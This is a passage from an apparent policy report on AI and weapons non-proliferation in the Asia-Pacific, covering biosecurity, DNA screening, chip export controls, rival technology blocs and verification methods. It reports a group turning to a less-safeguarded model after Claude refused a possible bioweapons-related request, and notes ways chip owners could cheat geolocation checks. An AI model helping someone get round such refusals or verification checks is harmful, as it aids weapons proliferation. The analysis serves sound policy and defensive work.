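The trial measured how much AI helped beginners, but professional scientists can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) describes these as attempts to develop such weapons, but the evidence does not establish that.

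One group wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic could tell that a military research institute would do the work, but did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service spent weeks on research into making bird flu spread more easily between people. The company did not name the country, but the places where it does not offer its service include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

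Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, what the cases show. He replied that nobody could tell from them whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. All the viruses were existing public health threats, and the US military also studies infectious diseases. Some of the scientists had hidden their location, perhaps for secrecy or perhaps just because they wanted the best tools, as researchers everywhere do. Before drawing a conclusion, Koblentz would want to know about a scientist's publications, institution and funding, which a government might be able to see but an AI company mostly can't.

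The case of the mosquito-borne virus also shows that one company's safeguards may not be enough. When Claude refused to help, the group took its request to a different model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has not said which model that was or whether it answered. Anthropic could have warned the other developer, but no rule in the region requires AI companies to alert each other or the country where the research is taking place.

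All five cases involved older or less capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and records no biological misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. In a separate 30-day search, the company found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions", most of which it considered ordinary civilian science.

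### What regional bodies do

Asia's disease and weapons experts have only recently begun meeting regularly. CSCAP, an unofficial network of security experts, held the first meeting of its biosecurity study group in Singapore on 10–11 March 2025. Singapore's Asia Centre for Health Security helped organise the meeting, and experts from Singapore, New Zealand and Japan chaired it.

According to RSIS's *CSCAP Study Group Meeting on Biosecurity and Health Security* (2025), participants from security, public health, universities and the biotechnology industry discussed pandemic preparedness, emerging technologies and how countries carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. They also discussed verification, which governments had hardly negotiated for two decades. Southeast Asian officials can send a public health specialist to such a meeting without appearing to accuse anyone. The group must next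 choose which problems to concentrate on, and it heard about a new study of biosecurity in Southeast Asia to help it decide.

ASEAN's official work runs mainly through health ministries. In July 2026 the foreign ministers of the ASEAN Regional Forum praised the ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases and the ASEAN Biological Threats Surveillance Centre in their paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, so they see at least some connection between disease surveillance and non-proliferation. A surveillance centre can detect an unusual cluster of illness whether it came from a market, a laboratory accident or an attack, but it is much less suited to finding out who was responsible.

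The Forum has also trained officials to respond to an attack. The Philippines and the United States ran a course in Manila on 20–22 January 2026 on how to design exercises against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. A country that can write its own exercises can repeat them without waiting for foreign trainers. It could easily add AI to the scenario, for instance by having a foreign AI company report a suspicious user to a ministry it has never contacted. Officials would have to decide who receives the warning, whether the police may act on it, and which neighbours to tell. Such an exercise would cost little and reveal no military secrets.

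China's best-known contribution is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, wrote them after China and Pakistan proposed a code of conduct for biologists. The ten principles ask scientists and their institutions to follow the law, weigh the risks of their research, train their staff and take care over what they publish. Nobody enforces them, and the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention did not endorse them. But Chinese and American experts agreed on the text while their governments were quarrelling over the origin of COVID-19, and a laboratory could apply the same principles to AI tools without new negotiation.

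### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who wants to turn a model's advice into an organism needs biological material. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Careful companies compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a good reason to want it. This screening works the same way whether the buyer got the idea from a textbook, an American chatbot or an open-weight Chinese model.

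Screening of synthetic DNA orders is mostly voluntary. Several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and promised to do it, and an international technical standard published in 2024 covers it. At the end of 2025, none of the five governments below appears to have had a law requiring every DNA company to screen its orders and customers. Their laws mostly control who may keep or trade dangerous organisms.

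| Country | Main rules | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| China | Biosecurity Law (2021) | Purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, which buyers must register and private individuals may not own |
| Japan | Infectious diseases law, amended in 2006 | Possession of dangerous pathogens |
| South Korea | Infectious diseases law; Synthetic Biology Promotion Act, passed in 2025 | Possession of high-risk pathogens; the second law mainly promotes the industry but also deals with safety |
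| Singapore | Biological Agents and Toxins Act (2005) | Possession, import and transfer of listed agents |
| Australia | Security Sensitive Biological Agents scheme (2009) | Laboratories' holdings and transfers of listed agents |

Export controls provide some protection. Australia, Japan, South Korea and India belong to the Australia Group, whose members require permission to export certain pathogens and their genetic material. China and Singapore are not members. The group's rules cover only exports, so they don't restrict sales between companies in the same country.

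A common rule on screening DNA orders would be one of the more useful measures Asian governments could agree on. Customers whom one company turns away can try another, so companies that screen carefully risk losing business to those that don't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. China would have to take part because it has a large share of the industry. Governments would also need to help pay for better screening software as AI tools for designing DNA improve. Poorer countries have less reason to object to screening than to limits on AI models, because legitimate laboratories could still buy what they need. The rule would do little to stop state weapons programmes, which can make their own DNA.

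### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970, many considered biological weapons militarily unreliable. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. Britain proposed a way to investigate suspected use, but the Soviet Union resisted international inspections. Western governments, which also doubted that inspectors could detect violations, accepted a ban without inspections. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and it can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample and destroy it within days. The Soviet Union then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

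A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia became the first country to use this procedure in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. Convention members are also supposed to report each year on their laboratories and outbreaks as a confidence-building measure, but little more than half do.

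From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required members to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. This was the closest they came to a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The pharmaceutical industry shared the concern about secrets. Members then largely dropped verification from their agenda until December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification.

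The group missed its goal of reaching agreement by the end of 2025, and the convention still had no inspectorate in 2026. The group's mandate runs until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. The most widely supported ideas are a fund to help poorer members and a scientific advisory body. The advisory body would be well placed to assess what AI can do in biology, and it would give every government the same evidence instead of leaving each to rely on companies' reports. But members decide by consensus, and some will not accept these two measures without progress on verification.

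In September 2025, Donald Trump complicated the American position by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work. Software might help sort through trade data and scientific publications, but it cannot physically inspect a laboratory, and governments would still have to decide what information to hand over.

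### The chemical weapons organisation and AI

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological weapons because an army needs tonnes of them, and the factories that make them leave behind equipment, waste and records. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends inspectors to declared military sites and ordinary chemical plants. It has no access to North Korea, which has not joined the convention. North Korean agents were widely blamed for killing Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of the country's leader, with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

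The OPCW has paid more direct attention to AI than the biological convention's members have. GovConExec's *Disarmament Organizations List Benefits, Concerns Over Access to AI, Other Emerging Technologies* reported that OPCW official Hong Li warned at a UN event that language models could enable people to make chemical weapons on their own. The organisation has set up a temporary working group to study the question. The group can only advise, but its reports go to a body that already has inspectors, laboratories and a budget.

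The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making or keeping any toxic chemical to harm people, including one not yet invented, so a new poison designed with AI would be illegal from the start. Routine inspections, however, depend on lists of known chemicals, and members must agree before adding another. Inspectors are also guided by declarations, which would not include an amateur working in a rented room. Police, customs officers and chemical suppliers would be more likely to notice such a person.

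A Chinese government white paper in late 2025 discussed the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it appears to be the first central government policy document to do so explicitly. The white paper does not mention AI in its sections on nuclear and biological matters, perhaps because China wanted to highlight its leading role in an OPCW workshop on AI and chemical safety. China's interest gives other governments an opportunity to work with it on chemical risks through the OPCW. Most governments in the region are already members, so they would not have to create a new forum or agree on what counts as military AI.

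### Whether health cooperation is the place to start

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that a few states hold nuclear weapons in known places, whereas AI capabilities spread widely and quickly. A hotline between two capitals suits missiles better than AI. By several accounts, the channel agreed in September is for now only an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney argues in a policy brief for Pacific Forum that Washington and Beijing both have an interest in managing the biological risks of open models but have largely neglected them.

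Health is a good starting point for cooperation. Every country gains when its neighbour detects an outbreak sooner, and the benefits during natural epidemics justify the work even if nobody ever attacks. Health ministries already exchange data, and they can cooperate without any government having to admit to a military programme or give anything up.

The main weakness is that health officials have no authority over state weapons programmes. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites in explaining its safeguards, US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. American officials have accused Russia and North Korea of pursuing biological weapons and have questioned China's and Iran's compliance. All but Iran take part in the ASEAN Regional Forum, and a health ministry would be unlikely to challenge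 any of them.

Fears of a biological arms race between states may be overstated. The Center for Global Security Research, part of a US nuclear weapons laboratory, summarises an article making this case in its biosecurity reading list (2026). The article argues that states have struggled to find a military use for biological weapons, and that while AI lowers some barriers, testing and delivery remain the hardest parts. It recommends better intelligence and defences against a small number of persistent offenders, but intelligence agencies rarely share such work with a 28-member forum.

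But the evidence on uplift strengthens the objection. The trial found at most a modest benefit for novices, while the scientists in Anthropic's cases used the models repeatedly and made some effort to get access to them. If AI helps trained people most, it may help a well-funded state laboratory more than a small group of amateurs, and health cooperation is not designed to deal with either. Disease surveillance would still limit the damage from an attack, whoever carried it out.

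Health cooperation is also more political than its supporters suggest. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization in 2007 because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on terms for sharing samples and vaccines. In July 2021 China rejected the organisation's plan for a second investigation into the origin of COVID-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Governments cooperate more readily on responding to outbreaks than on tracing their origins, which is where an investigation of a suspected weapon would have to start.

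The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack without a vote in the Security Council, and did so in Syria in 2013. He has no permanent inspectors for biological cases and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. Asian governments could nominate more disease specialists and have their laboratories practise together, which would also prepare them for natural epidemics. The specialists would arrive only after an attack and would need the host government's permission to visit the affected area.

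## Chip export controls and rival technology groupings

The United States controls what happens to American AI chips in Malaysia or Singapore without asking the host government's permission, which UN weapons investigators must do. Under its export controls, companies need a licence to send the most advanced chips to certain buyers, and the controls apply again when the chips change hands. No other limit on AI in the Asia-Pacific comes with licences, fines and prison sentences. The controls are also a large part of why Beijing distrusts American proposals on AI safety.

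Chips are easier to control than software because a smuggler has to move each one physically, whereas anyone can copy a model. A developer also needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Nvidia designs most of them in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.

### What the United States restricts

The United States first imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, which gives Washington some influence over factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes how the controls tightened over a long period, with several reversals.

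Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that issues export licences, presumed that it would refuse them for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review for certain chips, which opened the way for limited sales of Nvidia's powerful H200. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen customers so that nobody uses the chips remotely without authorisation.

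The rules depend on who owns a company as well as where it is. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, for example in Kuala Lumpur, as they had since November 2023. But a Chinese company could still rent computing power over the internet from someone else's data centre, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) noted that BIS let legitimate data centres continue operating for the time being.

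BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

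The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule covers fairly modest projects. The computing power of linked sites is added together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several of them. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

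The rule's other main part requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption has a security argument behind it, since Washington can punish American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

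The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration wrote in January 2025 but the US government never enforced. It also removed the export category for the parameters of AI models. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June. But its standing controls are now much more thorough for the machines that train models than for the models themselves, although an armed group can obtain a dangerous model far more easily than a data centre.

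### How the rules reach other governments

Malaysia has tried to satisfy the United States without siding with it against China. In July 2025 it began to require a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance American AI chips, and told companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Four months later, American prosecutors charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia was still on the November list despite its permit rule. The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes a government still determined to stay neutral. Malaysia also has a commercial reason to do so, because both countries have invested heavily in its data centres.

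Singapore's ministers say that no country has to enforce another's unilateral export controls, but that they expect companies to take those controls into account and won't tolerate deception. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers went on to Malaysia. Charging fraud let Singapore help the United States without adopting American export rules. Under this approach, a dealer who tells suppliers the truth about a Chinese customer may have committed no crime in Singapore.

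Company accounts make Singapore's role look larger than it is. Many international firms pay for chips through offices there but have them delivered elsewhere, and Singapore's government said in 2025 that deliveries to the country made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. But Stan mentions that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Washington has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

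Taiwan cooperates more closely because it regards China as a military threat. In 2024 analysts found a component made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer. Washington then told chip factories to presume an advanced chip falls under the controls unless they can show it doesn't, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to prove this. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to its own list of restricted buyers.

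Since July 2023, Japanese companies have needed permission to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to most countries. The regulation doesn't name China, though China is plainly the main concern. Japan has an advantage because it makes machines and materials that Chinese factories can't easily replace.

South Korea has more to lose than Japan, since Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in large Chinese factories that need American equipment. At the end of 2025, the United States withdrew the companies' open-ended permission to import this equipment and gave them annual licences for 2026. Seoul has mostly bargained for such exemptions and has not built a parallel system of its own. The annual licences keep the factories running, but they also let Washington ask for concessions at each renewal.

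None of the three is on the list of five countries that need licences because of diversion. The rule on renting still applies to them, so a data centre in Osaka that serves a large Chinese customer raises the same question as one in Johor.

### Whether chip controls are non-proliferation

The argument for the controls is based on nuclear policy. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by guarding enriched uranium and plutonium, because those are harder to obtain than knowledge of physics. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI, since few companies can make them and a frontier model needs many of them. If a future model could give real help with a biological weapon, limiting how many developers could build such a model would reduce the number of places it could leak from.

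Some supporters also think an American lead gives developers more time to work on safety. In a May 2026 policy memo, summarised by the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it competes with Chinese developers, though the argument could still be right. Bessent also doubted that China would be having the same diplomatic discussions if it were far ahead.

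Chip export controls leave a large gap in protection against AI-enabled proliferation, because a small group can download an open-weight model instead of training one. The controls may have left those models, many of them Chinese, further behind the American frontier, and even a few months of delay would be useful if defenders used the time. But nobody can measure how capable Chinese models would be without the controls, so people on both sides of the debate over them tend to find support for what they already believed.

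The NPT also recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, while no promise Indonesia could make would give it a right to advanced chips. An Indonesian company that wants them needs an American official's approval, under rules that Washington can change by itself and changed at least twice in 2026.

*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a position paper setting out China's objection, which Beijing took to a UN meeting on digital security in July. The position paper says that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and that each may choose its own path of technological development. India, Indonesia and Pakistan had made milder versions of the same complaint in their submissions on military AI. Because a hospital and an army can use the same chip, a licence officer who can't tell which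 will get it has a reason to refuse both.

American policy on Nvidia's H200 chip has made the security argument for export controls harder to defend. Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 per cent of the money from H200 sales to China. Governments don't usually charge a commission on exports they consider dangerous, so a Chinese official could fairly conclude that the restriction was always partly about trade. American officials can reply that the H200 is older than Nvidia's best products, so selling it does less harm.

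China and the United States each object to export controls that reach across borders mainly when the other imposes them. In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The controls would have applied to foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, but Beijing suspended them weeks later as part of a truce with Washington.

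American specialists disagree about how the controls affect diplomacy. Chris McGuire wants to pair talks with tighter controls because he thinks China sees American interest in talking as a chance to win concessions. Paul Triolo expects controls that portray Chinese progress as illicit to make technical exchanges harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would offer looser controls in return for a safety pact. The evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement. The controls didn't stop the two governments from starting a dialogue, but the talks have produced no limit on AI that either side can enforce.

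BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, an arrangement that a specialist quoted by Stan had never seen before. This may matter in Beijing because the Treasury also leads the AI talks, so Chinese officials discuss safety with the department that restricts their companies' access to chips. That makes it harder to keep the two issues separate, since concessions on one can more easily be traded for concessions on the other.

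### The peaceful-uses resolution and the supplier groups

In December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology "in the context of international security". The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, urged states to drop any that conflicted with their treaty obligations, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Its wording readily applies to chip export controls, though it isn't specifically about AI.

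The vote was 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions. Fewer than half of the participating states voted in favour, far less support than the resolutions on military AI later won. Supporters were mostly developing countries and included Russia and Pakistan. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Australia voted against, arguing in essence that the text would weaken controls that keep dangerous goods from weapons programmes. The Assembly adopted follow-up versions in later years, and the argument now recurs in its disarmament debates.

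The resolution was really aimed at a set of older groups whose members agree on which exports need a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India used imported civilian technology in its 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. None of these groups is a treaty, and members agree on common lists by consensus, then issue or refuse licences themselves.

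| Government | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pakistan, North Korea, Taiwan | No | No | No | No |
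| ASEAN's eleven members | No | No | No | No |

China and India have each been kept out of an export control group. China applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and was not admitted. India has sought to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016, but China has held up its application on the grounds that India never signed the NPT. India's position on peaceful uses is awkward because it tells the UN that nobody should restrict technology for development, yet it belongs to three groups that do so.

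No Southeast Asian state has a vote on the supplier groups' control lists, but several apply them. Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand all have strategic trade laws, and companies there have to follow categories that other governments negotiated. Australia's proposal to use the supplier groups for new technologies would extend this arrangement to AI. This would be quicker than writing a treaty, but ASEAN governments would again have to enforce rules they had no part in making.

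Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the natural forum for chip controls, and can block any change to it. Since 2024 the United States, Japan and some other members have instead adopted similar national controls on a few advanced technologies. This avoids the veto but also removes whatever legitimacy the arrangement had from including both sides of the Cold War.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica grouping with six other founding members, four of them in or near the region (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia). Its founding declaration is a political statement on economic security. The signatories want dependable supplies of minerals, chips and computing power, less dependence on suppliers that might coerce them, and better protection for sensitive technology.

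India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* reported 24 members by June, when 35 countries also endorsed a joint statement on AI. According to IANS's *India takes leadership role in US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026), membership has since reached 26. IANS also reports a $250 million fund with investors such as Singapore's Temasek and Japan's SoftBank, and plans for five working groups that India and other partners would lead.

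Pax Silica's working groups cover subjects including minerals, investment in chip factories and AI, but not weapons of mass destruction. One group would protect sensitive technologies from cyber threats. If its members treated the parameters of unreleased AI models as a sensitive technology, they could agree on how developers should guard them against theft, including by North Korean hackers. Pax Silica would then have some value against proliferation, although its purpose is to secure supply chains.

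Joining the initiative does not exempt a country from American controls. Singapore was a founding member, and eleven months later Washington listed it as a diversion risk. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, has also ruled out collective retaliation when another state uses trade to coerce a member. A country that joined and angered Beijing would have new sources of investment and minerals, but no promise that other members would retaliate on its behalf.

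### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a formal international body. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. Twelve were Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Russia among the founders. Stanciuc reports that WAICO had 38 members by August.

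The agreement places WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to promoting cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The published aims don't mention weapons, armed groups or export controls, though "safe" could cover all of them. With Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia as members, WAICO would be a good place to discuss the responsibilities of open-weight model developers to others, but China would have to raise a subject that its own companies would rather avoid.

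Xi has presented WAICO mainly as help for countries that the AI economy has left behind. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries, a weather system for 30 countries and application centres with partners that include ASEAN. These offers put the peaceful-uses argument into practice, and they are probably more persuasive than a resolution to a government that can't get American chips on acceptable terms. Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and both Beijing and its critics could quote that remark.

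Governments have tried not to choose between the groupings. Kazakhstan belonged to both in August. That month, according to Stanciuc, the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both. Enforcing that rule would damage work on proliferation. Warnings about a stolen model or a suspicious customer are most useful when they pass between countries that don't otherwise trust each other, and officials who meet only within their own grouping have fewer contacts to share them with.

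### What APEC's leaders said in Shenzhen

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) still includes both camps. Its 21 members include the United States, China, Russia and four of the five countries on the American diversion list. Taiwan is also a member, as an economy under the name Chinese Taipei. India and Pakistan are not members.

APEC leaders met on 18 and 19 November 2026 and adopted a "Shenzhen Outlook". Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) gives the full Chinese text, which describes APEC cooperation as voluntary, non-binding and based on consensus. In the one sentence on AI and security, the leaders encourage members to deal with risks such as data leaks, online fraud and the deliberate misuse of AI for malicious activities. An official could interpret that sentence as covering North Korea's false job applicants, and perhaps a chatbot that helps a poisoner, but it appears in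 a paragraph on the digital economy and contains no call for joint action.

The Outlook does not mention weapons or export controls. Its closest reference to the chip dispute is a statement that governments need to be transparent about policies, which could otherwise affect trade or disrupt supply chains. China and the United States could each read that statement as a criticism of the other, which probably explains its inclusion.

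Officials had suggested that a second text would include more. Two days before its adoption, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, spoke of an "important consensus" and a focus on safe deployment, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) described a Chinese draft that combined safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy.

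The adopted statement, on "Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity" (APEC, 2026), is about employment. In the full Chinese version, Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), AI appears only in the name of an existing APEC initiative, and the only safety the leaders mention is workplace safety. The working group on human resources will carry out the statement. If this is the text that China had proposed, negotiators dropped the safeguards. Trump's opposition to regulation is one likely reason, though other members may have wanted to keep the subject out of a trade forum.

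APEC was bolder in 2003, two years after the 11 September attacks, when its leaders met in Bangkok and promised to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to adopt effective export controls. Customs officials from both groupings still meet in its committees. Without asking anyone to endorse the American rules, Vietnam, which hosts APEC in 2027, could ask these officials to share information about the forged shipping documents that smugglers use to move both chips and laboratory equipment.

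## How compliance could be checked

An agreement on AI is easier to check when it concerns hardware, because customs officers can count chips but nobody can tell by looking at a chip what it will compute. The region's governments might ban any of four things: transferring controlled chips, training a model above a set size without notice, releasing models that give serious help with weapons, and letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Inspectors could check much of the ban on chip transfers but very little of the ban on AI launch decisions, although the launch ban is the closest to what American and Chinese leaders have already endorsed.

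Governments have hardly discussed how to check compliance. Bruun and colleagues find that most official talks on AI and security are still about terms and concerns. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by Chinese and Western scholars, goes further. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked, and cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

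### Controlled chips

Most ways of tracking chips work best with a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks that BIS, the American export licensing office, could put in place within about a year:

1. BIS or an approved auditor compares the export licence with invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs.
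2. Inspectors visit the data centre, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and test that the machines work.
3. Between visits, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office.
4. Trusted servers at known locations send signals to the chips and time the replies.

Inspectors have to test the servers because smugglers can fake them. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had set out non-working replicas for inspection, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already shipped to China.

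A return request does not need to cover many chips. If a company had secretly sold a tenth of its stock, a request for 30 chips picked at random would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time.

The timing check works because signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 200 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The check could not reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, but it could rule out China. Owners can cheat by delaying replies, using unusually fast private lines or taking control of one of the servers. The method also cannot find a chip that is still in its box. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia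 is developing its own.

American lawmakers may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, and in November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The chip industry's association called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would accept site audits instead of tracking. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Rehman objects that these audits would be "periodic" rather than random, which would give a company time to move whatever it wanted to hide.

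These are American checks on American exports. A regional agreement would need a more neutral arrangement, because few Malaysian or Chinese companies would willingly send their chips to a US embassy.

### Notice before a large training run

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a simple notification system. A developer tells its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power confirms this before giving access. The rule needs a threshold, usually the number of calculations used in training.

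Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer wants to finish a run of that size in 100 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but achieves only 40 per cent of that because it spends time waiting for data.

- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds.
- In that time one chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.
- 10²⁶ divided by that figure is about 29,000 chips.

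*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so this run would need about 29 megawatts. The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By the same arithmetic, a 100-day run would need 290 chips to reach the lowest limit and 290,000 to reach the highest.

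After a developer has given notice, inspectors would want to know whether it did what it declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the most detailed study of the methods, describe several checks that could work together:

1. The developer keeps records of its code, its training data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors can run tests on these records but cannot take them away.
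2. Inspectors choose short stretches of the run at random and repeat them on chips they trust. If the declared code and data turn one saved copy into roughly the next, the record is probably genuine.
3. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much work all the chips did. Inspectors subtract the declared work and see whether much is left over.
4. Devices on the cables sample the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared run should produce.

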